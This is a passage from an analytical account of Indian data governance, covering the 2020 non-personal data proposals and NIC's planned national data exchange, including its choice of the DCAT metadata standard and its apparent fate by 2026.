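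Their case against compulsory sharing was less convincing. They argued that it could discourage investment and hurt small companies more than large ones, which have more money to spend on compliance. But a law could exempt small companies, and their evidence came mainly from Europe. Their recommendation, to study the effects sector by sector before imposing a general rule, was more cautious.

In *CIS comments on the Revised Non Personal Governance Framework Report*, Bedi, Sinha and Nair (2020) responded separately to the December version. In the full text on the Centre for Internet and Society website, they argued that sharing data would do too little to offset the advantages that companies such as Google and Amazon gain from having so many users.

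The revised report still called for a national law and a new regulator, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Tracking India's Approach to Data Governance* (2021). The government accepted comments until 31 January 2021, and MyGov's consultation page, *Share your inputs on Draft Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), shows 704 submissions. The data protection law Parliament passed in 2023 covers only personal data, so it did not put the committee's framework into effect.

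## Technical work on a national data exchange

The 2020 proposals on non-personal data would have compelled companies to share some of the data they held. By 2023, NIC was building a platform on which companies and public bodies could share data on terms they set. Chattapadhyay co-wrote two papers about the platform.

The earlier one, *Modular and Extensible Metadata as a Foundation for Transformation of Indian Data Ecosystem*, is a chapter in the 2023 NCEG compendium. Chattapadhyay wrote it with Alka Mishra, Durga Prasad Misra, Ritu Ghai and Sitansu Mahapatra of NIC. It concerns the choice of a metadata standard for the platform. The five authors do not record who did what, but they thank a team from CivicDataLab, led by Gaurav Godhwani, for helping to evaluate the standards.

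### Data that people cannot find

India already had many data portals. NCEG lists separate ones for schools, urban cleanliness, patents, oceans, weather, farm research and car manufacturing, among others. A schools researcher will know the schools portal but may never have come across the weather department's, even if heavy rain explains why pupils miss class. Data.gov.in covers every sector, but only government bodies can publish on it. Because data was spread over so many sites, nobody could see which datasets people across the country were looking for.

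NIC planned a single exchange for all sectors. A ministry, company, university or charity could put a dataset or an API on it, or keep the data on its own website and give the exchange only a description. Either way, the provider would set the terms of access. The five authors wanted the exchange to become "the central metadata directory for all available data in India".

This was a lot to expect of a voluntary scheme. A car manufacturer gains little by telling its rivals what data it holds. The chapter gives many reasons why India would benefit from the exchange, but few why a particular company would take part.

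### Choosing a metadata standard

A shared directory needs descriptions that software can compare. If one portal has a field for the area a dataset covers and another puts the district's name in the title, a search by district will miss some of the data. The government had issued metadata standards for a few subjects, such as health, village councils and rural drinking water, but many others had none, and private bodies described their data in their own ways. NIC therefore wanted a common core of metadata that each sector could extend.

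It also called for support for the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. RDF breaks information into three-part statements, such as "rainfall dataset, has publisher, water department". Another organisation might state "water department, belongs to, Kerala". If both use the same identifier for the department, software can join the two statements and work out that the dataset comes from Kerala's government, even if the organisations lay out their records differently.

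The team reviewed six standards. PREMIS covers what an archive must record to preserve digital files for the long term, and RDF Data Cube describes statistics with several dimensions, such as unemployment by year, state and sex. Both are too specialised to describe everything on a national exchange. Gaia-X, a European project to link data infrastructure, has "self-descriptions" that cover the participating organisations and their services as well as the data. Each industry can extend them, which is close to what NIC wanted, but the five authors left Gaia-X out of their final comparison without explaining why.

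They compared the other three in detail. Dublin Core is a set of basic terms, such as title and creator, that data.gov.in already used. IS 18003, from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Unified Data Exchange* (2021), is a standard for sharing data between bodies such as city departments, companies and app developers. The Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT) is a W3C standard for describing datasets so that people can search separate catalogues together.

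| Feature | Dublin Core | IS 18003 | DCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports RDF | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sectors can extend it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works with other data platforms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles collections and catalogues | No | No | Yes |
| Types of resource | Not APIs or databases | Not databases | All |
| Defines access rights | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| International acceptance | Wide | Limited | Wide |
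| Active community | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Last updated | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |

DCAT equalled or beat the other two in every row of the comparison, and was the only one that handled catalogues and every type of resource. The American, British and European Commission data portals had adopted it, so it had already been used on the scale NIC had in mind. Health Data Research UK had extended it for medical research, which showed that a sector could add its own fields. Because DCAT builds on Dublin Core, NIC should be able to convert the existing descriptions on data.gov.in.

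The choice was sensible, but the standards were more closely matched than the table suggests. For IS 18003, the team cited only the first part, which covers the architecture of a data exchange, so the standard lost marks partly for not being a metadata vocabulary. The 2023 date for DCAT refers to a working draft of version 3. The latest finished version came out in February 2020, two weeks after the latest Dublin Core. The team also did not report any trial in which people described real datasets using each standard and others tried to find them.

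### A rainfall dataset in DCAT

As an illustration, suppose that a state water department keeps daily readings from its rain gauges on its own server. DCAT would describe them at three levels:

| Level | What it describes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | A publisher's collection of datasets | "Water department data", with the department's name |
| Dataset | The information itself, whatever the file format | "Daily rainfall by district, 2015 to 2025", with keywords and the area covered |
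| Distribution | One form in which people can obtain it | A spreadsheet file, with its download address and licence |

The department publishes this description, and the national exchange collects a copy, as it does from other publishers. A researcher who types "rainfall" and the name of the state into the central search finds the dataset, perhaps next to a university's figures on crop yields. The researcher follows the link and downloads the file from the department's server, so the exchange never holds the readings. If the department later offers the readings through an API as well, it can add the API to the description without creating a new dataset.

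The researcher may still be unable to combine the rainfall data with the crop yields, because DCAT standardises only the descriptions of datasets. If the department uses current district boundaries and the university uses those from 2011, someone has to reconcile them by hand. And if the department moves the file without updating its address, the researcher will find the description through the central search but not the data.

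Publishers would also need rules on which details to provide. The European Commission's portal has a version of DCAT for public-sector data. The five authors proposed no Indian equivalent, and without one a department could enter a title and little else.

### Artificial intelligence as a source of demand

The chapter treats AI mainly as a reason for wanting more data. NCEG notes that high-value datasets are "in great demand" for AI and machine learning, and argues that RDF support would help the exchange handle data prepared for training models. It also describes plans to use AI in the exchange's own search. It mentions privacy in general terms but does not discuss the risks of training models on shared data.

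They expected India's planned laws on personal and non-personal data to strengthen citizens' rights. This is more hopeful than the CIS submission that Chattapadhyay reviewed in 2020, which warned about the powers such rules would give the state. But five people wrote the paper for a government agency's project, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks. Chattapadhyay has made no other known statement on AI.

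The statistics ministry (MoSPI) has since argued more specifically, in *Using Administrative Data for Governance* (2026), that AI tools need explicit metadata, whereas a human analyst can work around inconsistent definitions and missing context. This underrates current models, which can often guess what a badly labelled column contains. But a government would not want to base its welfare lists on guesses, so it still needs good metadata.

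### The 2024 paper and the fate of the exchange

The later paper, "Unified Data Exchange: Accelerating India's Data Ecosystem", appeared at the ICEGOV conference in October 2024. The computer science bibliography dblp lists seven authors in *17th ICEGOV 2024* (2024), with Ghai first and Chattapadhyay last. They include all four of Chattapadhyay's co-authors from 2023 and two new co-authors, Usha Saxena and Sanjay Mahendru.

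The paper is four pages long and belongs to a track on how the public and private sectors govern digital economies. According to ICEGOV's *Trust and Ethical Digital Governance for the World We Want*, the conference received 157 submissions and published 63 papers, and reviewers did not know who wrote the submissions they assessed. The organisers' acceptance rate of 41.4% counts only full papers, and this one was probably too short to be a full paper.

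NIC's platform is hard to trace in the news because its name, "Unified Data Exchange", is also used elsewhere. It is the title of IS 18003, the standard that the NIC team turned down, and The Secretariat's *Untapped Treasure* uses it for a scheme at the roads ministry.

The best evidence that NIC's platform got past the design stage comes from CivicDataLab, which reports building a data catalogue, analytics and publishing tools with the agency. It also describes "smart contracts", programs that apply agreed terms automatically, to govern the exchange of data. The organisation trained officials and other prospective users. Its account is undated and doesn't give a launch date or the number of datasets or users.

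In March 2024, Alka Misra (the 2024 paper's spelling) presented a "vision" for a unified data ecosystem at a government workshop. According to MeitY, the electronics ministry, she then chaired a consultation on data exchange with chief data officers. NIC was evidently still seeking support from the people whose data it needed.

In May 2026, a committee of the government's most senior officials approved a new national framework for sharing data, described in MeitY's *Interoperable & Integrated Government Databases*. Under the framework, departments are to adopt several existing platforms, including API Setu, a gateway for APIs; AIKosh, the platform for AI datasets; and the India Urban Data Exchange, which uses IS 18003. MeitY also lists the national exchange platforms and tracks activity on three of them: API Setu, AIKosh and data.gov.in. In August 2026, Delhi alone recorded about 20 million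 transactions on API Setu. NIC's exchange is not named in this material, although NIC's director general sits on the committee that oversees the framework.

The national data exchange's absence from the list of platforms would mean little by itself, since the list also omits the India Urban Data Exchange, which the framework recommends. But PIB's *AI-Driven Transformation of India’s Statistical and Data Ecosystem* (2026), a survey by the government's press office, also leaves out the national data exchange while covering other public data platforms. The summary of MoSPI's note recommends AIKosh, the India Urban Data Exchange, the National Data and Analytics Platform and the states' own exchanges. For describing datasets, it recommends the ministry's National Metadata Structure 2.0 and does not mention DCAT.

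NIC's exchange may still exist under another name or as part of another platform, but it has almost certainly not become the central directory for all of India's data. States told MoSPI that their departments still share data largely through files and emails, the problem the exchange was meant to solve.

### Comparison with the 2013 proposals

The exchange takes up interoperability more fully than any other part of Chattapadhyay's 2013 agenda. Chattapadhyay had hoped that agencies would reorganise their records, but the 2023 design lets them leave the records as they are and describe them in a common format. This is more realistic but achieves less, because it would help people find two sets of district figures but would not make the figures agree.

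The design also partly supports Chattapadhyay's idea of letting local bodies and citizens' groups supply data. NCEG includes districts and village councils among the holders of useful data, and the exchange would be open to civil society organisations as well as government. Under DCAT, a municipality could run its own catalogue and still appear in a national search. The current plans may give states more of this independence, since MoSPI wants each state to aim for its own exchange portal by the end of 2028.

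The 2023 chapter, by five authors, does not take up the 2013 idea of letting people get data in person at places such as police stations. It mentions citizens at the end of a list of data analysts, developers, innovators, journalists, researchers and scientists. A searchable directory suits those professions better than it suits someone without internet access.

The proposal for the exchange leaves out the RTI Act, and with it the compulsory lists that Chattapadhyay had hoped would reveal unpublished datasets. A national directory could also reveal these datasets, but only if agencies had to list everything, and the exchange would let them choose what to list. Like NDSAP, the exchange would not require an open licence. DCAT has a field for the licence, but providers could enter any terms they liked.

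Some of these differences arise because Chattapadhyay wrote the 2013 analysis alone, as an outside critic of government policy, while the 2023 chapter explains a technical choice on behalf of a government team. The chapter does not mention the RTI Act, but this does not show that Chattapadhyay had given up on the idea. The government itself has moved further from the 2013 agenda. MeitY sums up the 2026 framework's approach as "be clear on intent and purpose" rather than "openness is better".
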